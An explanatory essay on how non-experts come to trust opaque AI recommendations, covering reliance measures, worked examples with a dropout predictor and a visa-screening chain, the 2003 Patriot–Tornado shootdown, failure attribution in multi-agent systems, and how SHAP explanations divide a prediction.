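# Explaining opaque AI recommendations to non-expert decision-makers, and the effect on their trust

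## What does it mean to trust an AI recommendation the right amount?

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system recommends an answer and a person decides whether to accept it. Banks use such systems for loans, hospitals for diagnoses and courts for bail. Universities could use them to identify students at risk of dropping out. For example, an officer in a student-support office might see a second-year student's grades, exams passed, tuition debt and family background alongside the system's prediction, "dropout". The student can get extra support only if the officer accepts the prediction. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) gave 298 people this task. Each person judged fifteen students, and the system was right about eleven of them.

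The officer has to decide how much to rely on the prediction without seeing how the system reached it. Researchers have long proposed attaching an explanation to the recommendation. Whether this works depends on the goal. An explanation might make people follow the advice more often. It might also help them follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which is much harder to achieve. The two effects are easy to confuse, partly because some of the most common measures cannot separate them.

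### Black boxes and non-experts

A system is a black box when its user cannot follow how it turns inputs into outputs. The company that sold the dropout predictor may refuse to disclose how it weighs debt against grades, or it may publish the formula in statistical notation that the officer cannot read. Other systems, such as a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, can be too complex for even the engineers who built them to follow. The term is relative to the user, so a predictor that is a black box to the officer may be clear to a statistician.

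A "non-expert" may lack knowledge of the subject, of AI, or of both. An officer with twenty years in student support may know nothing about machine learning and still notice when a prediction does not fit the student, because knowing the subject helps a person check the answer. A data scientist who joined the office last week knows how such systems tend to fail, which helps in judging the system that produced the answer, but does not know whether one failed exam in the second semester is alarming. A patient reading an AI assessment of a scan will often have neither kind of knowledge.

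Spillner and colleagues asked participants separately about their knowledge of university life and their experience with AI. Two-thirds thought they knew enough about university life to do the task. Few experiments recruit people who do the job being studied. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that 20 had used lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. In almost half of the 22, the task was unrelated to what the participants knew.

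### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

The standard definitions of trust and reliance come from *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on automation. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is the behavior that follows. For example, an officer trusts the predictor by believing that it is usually right and relies on it by accepting its prediction of "dropout".

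Researchers mostly measure trust by questionnaire, asking people how much they agree with statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy." That item comes from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), which also distinguishes trusting an adviser from accepting the advice. For example, a customer may distrust a bank adviser but still conclude that the adviser's suggestion is the best option available. Someone who generally trusts an adviser may also decide that a particular piece of advice is wrong.

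Lee and See explain the gap between trust and action using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action. Other factors also affect what people do, including workload, time and confidence in their own ability. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. An overworked officer may accept predictions on a Friday afternoon that they would have doubted on Monday.

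Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of only .25 between the trust that people reported and how often they agreed with the system, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Participants who rated their own knowledge of the subject as low reported less trust, yet they followed the advice about as often as everyone else. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a higher correlation of .425 between people's stated willingness to rely on a system and their actual agreement with it, but this still leaves more than four-fifths of the variation unexplained. A survey in which users say that an explanation increased their trust is therefore weak evidence about whether they will follow the next recommendation, and no evidence about whether they will follow recommendations in the right cases.

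### Too much, too little, and calibrated

Concern about misplaced trust predates present-day AI. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named two opposite failures in how people use automation: *misuse*, relying on it where they should not, and *disuse*, rejecting it when it would have helped. Lee and See give examples of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, refused to use automated controllers and lost their benefits.

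Research on AI advice uses new names for the same two errors. **Overreliance** is following a recommendation that is wrong, and **underreliance** is rejecting one that is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, trace these terms back to the earlier ones and add that people who overrely usually don't intend to hand over their responsibility.

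**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, which cites Parasuraman and Riley for the idea, describes people who defer to a system even when contrary evidence is available. The bias is one cause of overreliance, but the terms are not interchangeable. An officer who reads the whole file, thinks hard and still wrongly sides with the system has overrelied without showing automation bias. The bias can also be present when no mistake results, as when an officer accepts every prediction without checking on a day when all of them are right.

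**Calibrated trust** rises and falls with how likely the system is to be right. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capability and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. They also describe "resolution", which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between what the system does well and what it does badly. Resolution matters a great deal for individual decisions.

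Suppose, hypothetically, that the dropout predictor is right for 95% of students who came straight from school and 50% of those who returned to education as adults, and that adults make up a third of the intake. Across all students, it is right 80% of the time. An officer who gives every prediction an 80% chance of being right is correct on average. But the officer decides on students individually, and trusts every prediction about a school-leaver too little and every prediction about an adult far too much.

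The predictability of a system's errors limits how much resolution anyone can achieve. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person could learn, from random ones. If all of a system's errors were random, the best policy would be to always follow the system if it is more accurate than you are and never follow it if it is less accurate. Judging case by case helps only when something in the case, or in what the system displays about it, indicates an error.

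Lee and See list three kinds of evidence on which people base trust. *Performance* is the system's record of getting things right, *process* is how it works, and *purpose* is what its designers built it to do. A black box gives its user no evidence about process. An explanation, such as a list of the three facts that counted most towards a prediction of "dropout", is meant to provide some. Telling the user how often the system is right provides evidence about performance instead.

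### How researchers measure reliance

The simplest measure is the **agreement rate**, the share of decisions in which the person's final answer matches the system's. But people and systems often agree by coincidence, so the rate also counts cases where the person didn't rely on the system, such as an officer who would have said "dropout" anyway.

Many experimenters therefore ask for an answer, show the recommendation, then ask again. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the **switch rate** as the number of times people changed their answer to match the system, divided by the number of times they initially disagreed with it. This rate can be very different from the rate of agreement. In the dropout experiment, people agreed with the system 73% of the time, but those who had answered first and then saw a contradicting prediction switched to it in only 35% of cases.

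When the answer is a number, researchers can use the **weight of advice**:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the officer first puts a student's risk of dropping out at 20%, the system puts it at 60%, and the officer settles on 30%, the weight is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it outright.

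None of these figures account for whether the advice was correct. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that do. In a yes/no task, whenever the person's first answer differs from the system's, exactly one of them is right. **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switched to the system's answer when the system was right and they were initially wrong. **Relative self-reliance** is the share in which the person kept their answer when they were initially right and the system was wrong. Someone who always judged the advice correctly would score 100% on both.

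Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance have to be read together. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and those who saw the AI's predictions without explanations scored 30% on relative AI reliance and 72% on relative self-reliance. The researchers took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants switched for wrong advice in the other 28% of cases, almost as often as they switched for right advice (30%). This looks more like a general reluctance to switch than an ability to recognise wrong advice.

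Asking people for a first answer before they see the recommendation also has drawbacks. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, note that many workplaces show the recommendation from the start, and that a first answer may anchor the second. When people see the advice immediately, a researcher can still count how often they follow right recommendations and how often they follow wrong ones. The gap between the two rates measures **discrimination** in the statistical sense, which is the ability to tell good advice from bad.

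Researchers do not agree on how to define the right amount of trust. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the common definition of "appropriate reliance", which is agreeing with the system when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong, but notes that the literature does not define the term well. Schemmer and colleagues use "overreliance" only for cases where a person abandons a correct first answer, while Schoeffer and colleagues also use it for someone who follows a system more often than the system is right. All these definitions depend on hindsight. Following advice that had a 95% chance of being right is sensible, but it still counts as overreliance if the advice turns out to be wrong. A person's reliance is therefore better judged by rates over many cases than by a single decision.

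### One hundred cases

Suppose an officer decides 100 yes/no cases with help from a system that is right on 80 of them. Without explanations, the officer follows 70% of the right recommendations, which gives 56 correct decisions, and half of the 20 wrong ones. Rejecting the other ten wrong recommendations also gives correct decisions, because each case has only two possible answers, so the total is 66.

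Now add one of two explanations, A or B.

| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows right recommendations | 70% (56 of 80) | 85% (68 of 80) | 75% (60 of 80) |
| Follows wrong recommendations | 50% (10 of 20) | 70% (14 of 20) | 30% (6 of 20) |
| Discrimination | 20 points | 15 points | 45 points |
| Agreement rate | 66% | 82% | 66% |
| Correct decisions, system right on 80 | 66 | 74 | 74 |
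| Correct decisions, system right on 50 | 60 | 57.5 | 72.5 |

Both explanations raise the score from 66 to 74, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would judge them equally good. But A makes the officer more likely to accept both right and wrong advice, with a larger increase for wrong advice. B hardly changes how the officer treats right advice and sharply reduces acceptance of wrong advice. The agreement rate is misleading here. It rises by 16 points under A and does not change under B, so a researcher who took agreement as a sign of trust would conclude that A had built trust and B had had no effect.

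Schoeffer and colleagues offer a way to separate the gain from accepting more advice from the gain from choosing better which advice to accept. They calculate the expected score of a person who accepts advice at a given rate but cannot tell which recommendations are right. At an acceptance rate of 66%, that person would get 0.66 × 80 + 0.34 × 20 = 59.6 cases right, and at 82%, 69.2. Extra compliance alone would therefore add 9.6 correct decisions. Explanation A added only 8, because the officer became slightly worse at choosing which advice to accept. Under B, the acceptance rate stays at 66%, so all eight extra correct decisions come from choosing better. In a starker hypothetical example from Schoeffer and colleagues, the system is right 70% of the time and two aids each raise accuracy from 50% to 60%, but acceptance falls from 50% to 30% with one and rises to 90% with the other.

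The difference becomes clear when the system gets worse, for example at a university with different students, where the dropout predictor is right in only 50 of 100 cases. If the officer's habits persist, the officer gets 60 cases right without an explanation and 72.5 with B, but only 57.5 with A. The habits might not persist, since people who see a system fail can learn to follow it less. But that takes feedback, and the support office may wait a year or more to find out who dropped out.

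A would still do better than B if the system were more accurate. With 90 of 100 recommendations right, A would yield 79.5 correct decisions and B 74.5, because a person who follows a very good system closely will do well. At 80% accuracy, A leads people to accept 14 wrong recommendations and reject 12 right ones, compared with 6 and 20 for B. The better choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and on how sure anyone can be that the system's accuracy will hold.

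With either explanation, the officer gets 74 right, fewer than the 80 they would get by accepting every recommendation unread. That suggests the officer relies on the system too little. But under A, more than half of the officer's 26 mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests the officer relies on it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, find the same contradiction in published research and trace it to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which treats two separate failings as one.

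Guo and colleagues compare the real person with an ideal one who knows, in each case, how likely the system and the person are to be right. They then restrict the ideal person to siding with the system exactly as often as the real one does when person and system disagree, while still choosing the best cases in which to do so. The ideal person's loss from this restriction is *reliance loss*, which comes from following the system too often or too seldom overall. Any further loss by the real person is *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with questions from the American law-school admission test, they found that people followed the AI more than was ideal, but that nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling those participants to trust the AI less would therefore not have addressed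 the main problem.

Studies have found effects like those of Explanation A. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples made people more likely to switch to right advice but less likely to resist wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, with no sign that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong. Higher accuracy alone therefore does not show that trust has become better calibrated. Better calibration should widen the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice, and an experiment can detect this only if it counts the two separately.

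## Why is a recommendation harder to trace when several systems produce it?

The officer using the dropout predictor can at least compare each prediction with the student's grades and debts. When several systems work in sequence, the last one receives the others' outputs instead of the original material, which the person deciding may never see. Each system in the sequence can make it harder to follow a conclusion back to the data, components and people that produced it, an ability called *traceability*.

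*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviewed decision-support products for military commanders and found several firms already promoting tools that combine data fusion (merging feeds from many sources), computer vision, anomaly detection and language models.

### What combining systems adds to opacity

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons a system can be a black box: secrecy, the user's lack of technical training, and complexity. Disclosure helps with secrecy and education with lack of training, but neither does much about complexity.

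A customer or a court can press the owner of a single secret system for answers, but a chain of five systems may have five owners, each protecting its own part, and possibly nobody with the right to see the whole. Training people to understand the systems is also harder, because the parts call for different kinds of knowledge. A linguist who can judge a machine translation may not know how a statistical risk score works, so almost everyone is a non-expert about some part of the chain.

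Complexity changes the most when systems are chained, because it then comes from the interactions between them as well as from each system. Even simple, readable components can together behave in ways nobody planned. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study of British intelligence assessment, that when models act on data from other models, errors can build up or interact unpredictably.

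### One chain, step by step

Suppose an official must decide whether to refuse a man a visa. The evidence against him is a phone call in Arabic, which the official does not speak. Five automated systems process the call before a colleague briefs the official. This example and its numbers are invented.

**Speech recognition** turns the audio into Arabic text. On a bad line, the applicant says he will hand something over to a man named either Hassān or Hasan, two different Arabic names. The software gives Hassān a 70% chance and Hasan 30%, but the transcript shows only "Hassān". It also leaves out the applicant's laugh, which might have suggested to a listener that he was joking.

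**Translation** turns the text into English. The two names are spelled differently in Arabic, but English speakers commonly write both as "Hassan", so someone reading the English can't see that there were two possible names. The software also has to choose an English word for the thing being handed over, and it picks "shipment", though "parcel" would have worked as well.

**Name matching** compares "Hassan" and his surname with a watchlist, which includes a smuggler called Hassān. Other men share the smuggler's full name, so the software estimates a 60% chance that this man is the smuggler, assuming the name is right. That is above the agency's threshold, so the software passes on only the word "match".

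The applicant's risk score is 90 out of 100 if his contact is a listed smuggler and 10 if not. The scoring system receives "match" and returns 90. The score does not show the 60%, so a reader cannot tell it from a 90 based on a confession.

**A language model** then summarises the file: "The applicant arranged a shipment with a known smuggler." The sentence is fluent, but it omits the score and the word "match". That word at least suggested a comparison that could be wrong.

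**The briefing** takes two minutes. The colleague tells the official that the applicant was on the phone arranging a shipment with a smuggler, and no longer mentions any software. If the official asks how sure the agency is, the colleague can truthfully answer that the applicant scored 90 out of 100.

Now suppose each system had also passed on the probability that its answer was right. The chance that the contact is the listed smuggler is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Weighting the two possible scores by their probabilities gives 0.42 × 90 + 0.58 × 10, or about 44. In the original case, no system malfunctioned, but each passed on only its most likely answer, which was then treated as certain. As a result, the combined answer was more likely to be wrong than right.

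### Why the errors do not simply multiply

If five independent steps are each right 95% of the time, all five are right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). With ten steps, the figure is about 60%. The accuracy of individual steps can therefore be a poor guide to the accuracy of the whole chain, although real errors are rarely independent.

Suppose one call in ten comes over a bad line, and each of the five systems is right on 99% of clear calls and 59% of bad ones. Each is still right 95% of the time overall. All five are right on 86% of calls, up from 77%, but that combines 95% of clear calls with only 7% of bad ones. As with the dropout predictor and its adult students, the average doesn't show where the failures are.

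Like bad lines, shared gaps in training data can cause several systems to fail on the same calls. Probasco and colleagues warn against using software tuned to one dialect of Arabic to assess social movements across the Middle East. If developers trained a speech recogniser and a translator on the same dialect, both would tend to fail on callers who speak other dialects.

Errors also cause further errors. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes a test called ChainSWE, in which AI systems fix a series of bugs in the same software. The systems fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the testers reset the code to a correct state before each one, but 36.5% when the systems had to build on their own earlier work. Inherited mistakes accounted for 48% of the later failures.

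However, an error in one step does not always make the final answer wrong. If the translator writes "parcel" for "shipment", a risk score that doesn't depend on that word will be unaffected. The chance that the final answer is right is therefore not the same as the chance that every step is right.

For similar reasons, multiplying the confidence scores of a chain's components does not usually give the chain's reliability. It worked in the visa case only because the 60% was the chance of a correct match *given* that the name was right. Real scores are seldom defined this way. A name matcher may report how similar two spellings are, which is not a probability, and a risk score of 90 does not mean a 90% chance. Even a score that looks like a probability may be miscalibrated. For example, a recogniser may be right about only 75% of the answers it marks as 90% certain.

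Agreement between systems is also weaker evidence when they share an error. In the visa case, the transcript, the risk score and the summary all support the same conclusion, and the official might count them as three pieces of evidence even though they all come from the same bad recording.

A loop in the chain can make the problem worse over time. Suppose 1% of calls in each of two dialects are worth investigating. Analysts use the risk score to choose which calls to check, and it leads them to 900 in dialect A and 100 in dialect B, so they find nine suspicious calls in A and one in B. If the supplier retrains the model on the number of finds, dialect A will look nine times as dangerous, although the rate is the same in both. The new model will then send analysts even more calls in A, and what they find will seem to confirm its scores. Hughes and colleagues describe this kind of loop, in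 which a biased model influences the collection of similarly biased data and then gives its predictions on that data higher confidence scores. An official who sees confidence rise from one year to the next might reasonably think the system has improved.

### Why explaining the last system is not enough

If the official asked why the score was 90, a good explanation might be that contact with a listed smuggler added 80 points to a starting score of 10. This explanation would be faithful, since it correctly describes what caused the scoring system's output. But it would leave out the 60%, the second name and the laugh, which the official needs to know about. The scoring system contains none of these details and treats "match" like any other input.

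An explanation of the last component can describe the outputs of the earlier ones, but not how they were produced. It may do harm by presenting an earlier component's guess as a reason. Explaining the whole chain would require explaining each component and recording what passed between them, which is harder when different companies supply the components. The agency may have bought the risk score from one company, which rents its translation software from another. The second company may not keep the audio, or its contract may not require it to share the alternatives its software rejected.

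Updates also make a recommendation harder to trace later. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91% of machine-learning models got worse as new data diverged from their training data, so suppliers have good reason to keep replacing them. Suppose the translation company installs a new model without telling anyone. The agency chose its name-matching threshold to suit the old model's spellings, so the name matcher may now produce more false matches even though nobody has changed it. If the applicant appeals, rerunning the recording through the chain may produce a different transcript. Without a record of which version handled the call, the agency cannot reconstruct its own decision.

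### The Patriot and the Tornado

Combined automated systems caused this kind of trouble long before modern AI. In March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot tracked objects by radar and classified them by criteria that people had programmed into its computer, so it had none of the opacity of a neural network. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the official summary of the RAF inquiry, lets readers follow what went wrong at each stage.

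The first problem was on the Tornado, in its *identification friend or foe* (IFF) system, which answers a coded radio challenge to show that the aircraft is friendly. The IFF passed its ground test, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely reason was a power failure, and some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. There were procedures for flying with a broken IFF, but the crew could not follow them without knowing that theirs had failed.

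A second IFF code, which all coalition aircraft used, might have identified the Tornado, but the battery had not loaded it. The inquiry thought poor communications might have contributed to this. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They therefore also lacked a wider picture of which aircraft were in the air.

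The Patriot's computer then had to classify an object that did not answer. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, were very broad, covering the many types available worldwide. A Tornado starting its descent met them. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. They had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They followed their rules of engagement and fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

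As in the visa case, an uncertain result was treated as a fact. Silence from an aircraft can mean that it is hostile, that its IFF is broken or that the battery lacks the right code, but the symbol on the screen did not show which. This mattered because there were so many friendly flights and so few enemy missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the period, while Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If even one flight in a thousand had a silent IFF fault (an invented rate), friendly aircraft would have failed to answer on about 41 flights.

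The board also found that people tended to assume that the various air-defence systems shared their data and agreed on what they were tracking, but the links for doing so were "simply not there". According to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory report, operational tests had already shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft and missiles, but this was never included in operators' training. The crew were fully trained but did not know how the system tended to fail. US Patriot units made eleven engagements in the war, two of which hit friendly aircraft.

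Tracing the cause afterwards was slow, and the British and American investigations differed in emphasis. The RAF inquiry took twelve months, partly because American technical data was hard to obtain in a form British investigators could use, according to the Select Committee on Public Accounts' *Twenty-First Report*. The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, and the defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report, reports that the American investigation put more weight on the Tornado's IFF. Both accounts are compatible with the evidence. A working IFF would have prevented the shooting, and tighter criteria or a crew that waited probably would have too. The Defense Science Board concluded that the friendly-fire incidents in general often left too little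 data to establish exactly what had failed.

### What helps, and how much

The most direct remedy is a **provenance record**, which lists each step's inputs and outputs and which version of which system performed it. The best evidence of its value comes from systems of AI agents, in which several language models share a task, use tools and pass results to one another. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failed runs of such systems and had language models look for the agent and step responsible. With full records, the models found the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. With only a record of each agent's outputs, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. Most of the drop came from hiding each agent's inputs, the information it had when it acted.

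So an agency that files only the transcript, the score and the summary keeps the less useful part of the record. But even with the full record, the models failed to find the right step in seven cases out of ten.

Recording where a claim came from may also change how the next system treats it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report an experiment in which researchers put identical wrong claims into a language model's input, either as the model's own earlier reasoning or as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from elsewhere. The claims were about mathematics and logic, so we can only guess whether the same would happen with a summary of a visa file. Still, the result is a reason to pass on "match, according to the name matcher" instead of just "match".

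**Passing uncertainty along** would have changed the visa score from 90 to 44. Hughes and colleagues recommend several techniques for this, including calibration, which adjusts a system's scores so that answers it marks as 70% certain are right about 70% of the time. Their research consisted mainly of interviews, focus groups and a simulated exercise, so it does not measure how much these techniques improve a chain of systems. Passing uncertainty along also requires every later system to accept a list of possibilities, and many accept only one value. Some uncertainty will remain whatever the engineers do. Probasco and colleagues compare it to tossing a fair coin. A thousand tosses can establish that heads comes up half the time, but they don't help anyone predict the next toss.

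Hughes and colleagues also want language models to cite their sources accurately, so that analysts can verify what the models write. This helps with the last link. If the summary cites the translated transcript, the official can check that the word "shipment" is there. But the error is already in the translation, where it looks like a fact. The official could catch it only if the citation led to the recording and an Arabic speaker listened to it.

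#### Finding the step that failed

An ordinary program often stops with an error message where it fails. An AI agent may carry on, and the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026). Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether language models can use the log of a failed run to identify the agent and the step at fault. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first such benchmark, Who&When, with logs from 127 systems. In October 2026, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues) reported results on the same benchmark for newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1,140 much longer failed runs.

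| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results in 2025, Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, short logs (about 9 steps), five newer models, Zheng and colleagues | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Who&When, long logs (about 29 steps), same five models, Zheng and colleagues | 57–82% | 25–39% |
| LongRCA Bench (about 156 steps), best method, Zhang, Feng and colleagues | 51.1% | 24.1% |

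Newer models do much better than those of 2025, at least on short logs. The figures for long logs are less certain because they are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests a test set of only 28 cases. On a 200-case sample from LongRCA Bench, the best method's score for finding the step rose to 30% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3, both stronger models. The rows of the table differ in task as well as log length, so they do not show how much of the difficulty comes from length.

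One LongRCA failure shows why the task is hard. An agent planning a trip recorded the price of one night's lodging as the price of two. Later checks corrected a different mistake in the budget but left the lodging total unchanged. Anyone reading the log would see that the budget had been checked and corrected, which would seem like a reason to trust it.

People find the task hard too. When two annotators independently studied the same LongRCA log, they chose exactly the same step 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of pairs their answers were more than 20 steps apart. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. The paper argues that many failures have several reasonable explanations, so a benchmark that accepts only one will mark good answers as wrong. In its tests, which accepted several answers,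 models that made repeated attempts found many of the steps the experts had named.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the cause. LongRCA Bench defines it as the earliest decisive error that nobody repaired, which is the wrong price in the trip example. Chen and colleagues would blame a later checker if catching such errors was its job, because the system could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. The two investigations of the Tornado differed in a similar way. More data would not settle this kind of disagreement, because the answer depends on whose job it was to prevent the failure.

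Pakhomov and Nijkamp raise a more basic objection to all methods that only read logs. A log shows what happened before a failure, but not whether the failure would have happened anyway. To find out, an investigator has to return the system to an earlier state, change one thing and run it again. Chen and colleagues tried a version of this, which raised the share of correctly identified steps from 30% to 33%.

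Rerunning a system can mislead an investigator even when the reruns agree with one another. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated system at 24 points and restored five copies from each. The copies always agreed with one another, but at up to 20 of the 24 points they behaved differently from the original run because the saved state left out the position of the random-number generator. Once the researchers restored that as well, every copy matched the original. With a commercial model on a supplier's servers, an exact rerun may not be possible.

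All these tests start from a run known to have failed, and in the main test by Chen and colleagues the models also had the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, the models found the right step 26% of the time instead of 30%. The visa official knows neither whether the chain has failed nor what the correct answer is. But rerunning a chain with one thing changed can help before a decision as well as after a failure. If the agency replaces "match" with "no match", the score falls from 90 to 10, which shows the official that the case depends on whether two men are the same person. If the agency replaces "Hassān" with "Hasan" in the Arabic text, the score stays at 90 because the translation spells both names the same way, which shows the official that the chain does not distinguish between the two men.

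## Does an explanation show how the system reached its recommendation?

Rerunning a system with one input changed shows what its answer depends on, but few decision-makers can do this. Instead, they usually get an explanation that the supplier has attached to the recommendation. Suppose a bank's system estimates that an applicant has an 80% chance of failing to repay a loan. The applicant owes €50,000 and started a new job three months ago. The bank's policy is to refuse anyone above 45%, so the system recommends refusal, and a loan officer has to decide whether to agree.

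Most explanations of this kind are *post-hoc*, meaning a separate method produces them after the system has made its prediction. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops such methods. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, sorts the common types by the question each one answers.

### What the loan officer might see

**Feature attribution** explains a prediction by scoring how much each input, or *feature*, contributed to it. Two widely used methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME generates many made-up applicants similar to the real one, records the system's prediction for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to those predictions. The weights are the scores. SHAP compares the system's output with and without each feature, then uses a formula from game theory to divide the difference among the features. The officer might see "debts: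 +30 points, new job: +20 points".

**Heat maps** use colour to show the same kind of score. If the bank's system also reads the applicant's covering letter, a heat map might shade the words "new position" dark red. On a medical scan, it would shade groups of pixels.

**Similar examples** are past cases for which the system made a similar prediction, such as three earlier applicants with large debts and new jobs. The officer has to work out which similarities affected the prediction. If all three also lived in the same district, the examples don't show whether the system used that fact.

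**Counterfactuals** describe a change to the input that would have changed the result: "If the applicant owed €20,000 or less, the system would have recommended approval." Ideally this is the smallest such change. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) points out that in practice software searches by rules of thumb and may return a larger one. An **anchor** is a rule under which the result would usually stay the same, such as "owes over €20,000 and has been in the job for under a year". It comes with a precision, the share of applicants fitting the rule who get the same result.

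**Narrative explanations** give the reasons in prose. A language model might write one from the SHAP scores, or from the application form alone, with no information about how the bank's system works. The officer may not be able to tell which source the model used.

When a language model makes the recommendation itself, it can explain its answer afterwards or work through the case in writing before answering. Researchers call the reasoning written before the answer a *chain of thought*, and models trained to produce a lot of it *reasoning models*.

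The alternative to all of these is a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short table or a scorecard that adds points for each risk. It needs no separate explanation because anyone can follow the calculation.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

Suppose the bank's system uses only two features: whether the applicant owes more than €20,000 (A) and whether they have been in their job for less than a year (B). SHAP usually compares an applicant with the average of many others. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose it uses a single reference applicant for whom neither A nor B is true. The system's output is 0.30 if neither is true, 0.50 if only A is true, 0.40 if only B is true and 0.80 if both are true.

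The score of feature j, its *Shapley value*, is

φ(j) = Σ [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(J with j) − v(J) ]

Here d is the number of features, J is a set of features that doesn't include j, |J| is the number of features in it, and v(J) is the output when only those features take the applicant's values. The sum runs over every such J. The formula averages the change in output from adding j, over every order in which the features can be added one at a time.

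Two features can be added in two orders. Adding A first raises the output from 0.30 to 0.50, a change of 0.20. Adding it second raises the output from 0.40 to 0.80, a change of 0.40. A's score is the average of these changes, 0.30. For B, the changes are 0.10 and 0.30, so its score is 0.20. The two scores add up to 0.50, the difference between this applicant's output of 0.80 and the reference applicant's 0.30.

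The scores fully account for the gap, but only relative to that reference applicant. A different reference could give different scores for the same person and the same system. Paying off the debts would lower the risk by 0.40, from 0.80 to 0.40, even though their score is only 0.30. The score is smaller because debts and a new job together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP splits this extra risk equally between them.

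A second system could give the same scores without any joint effect:

| Applicant | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Large debts only | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| New job only | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Shapley values (debts, job) | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.20 |

If an applicant paid off the debts, their score would fall to 0.40 under the first system and they would get the loan, but it would fall only to 0.50 under the second and the bank would still refuse. The officer could not tell from the explanation which advice to give.

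The scores also describe the system, not the world. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LIME marking age as important in a loan decision. This does not show that age causes people to default. Age may stand in for something else, or the model may use it only to correct another input, for instance by comparing an applicant's savings with what is normal at that age. Age could then get a high score even if it had no relationship with default.

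### What makes an explanation faithful

An explanation is *plausible* if it sounds reasonable to its reader and *faithful* if it is true of the system. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to produce the output. A faithful explanation doesn't have to list every calculation.

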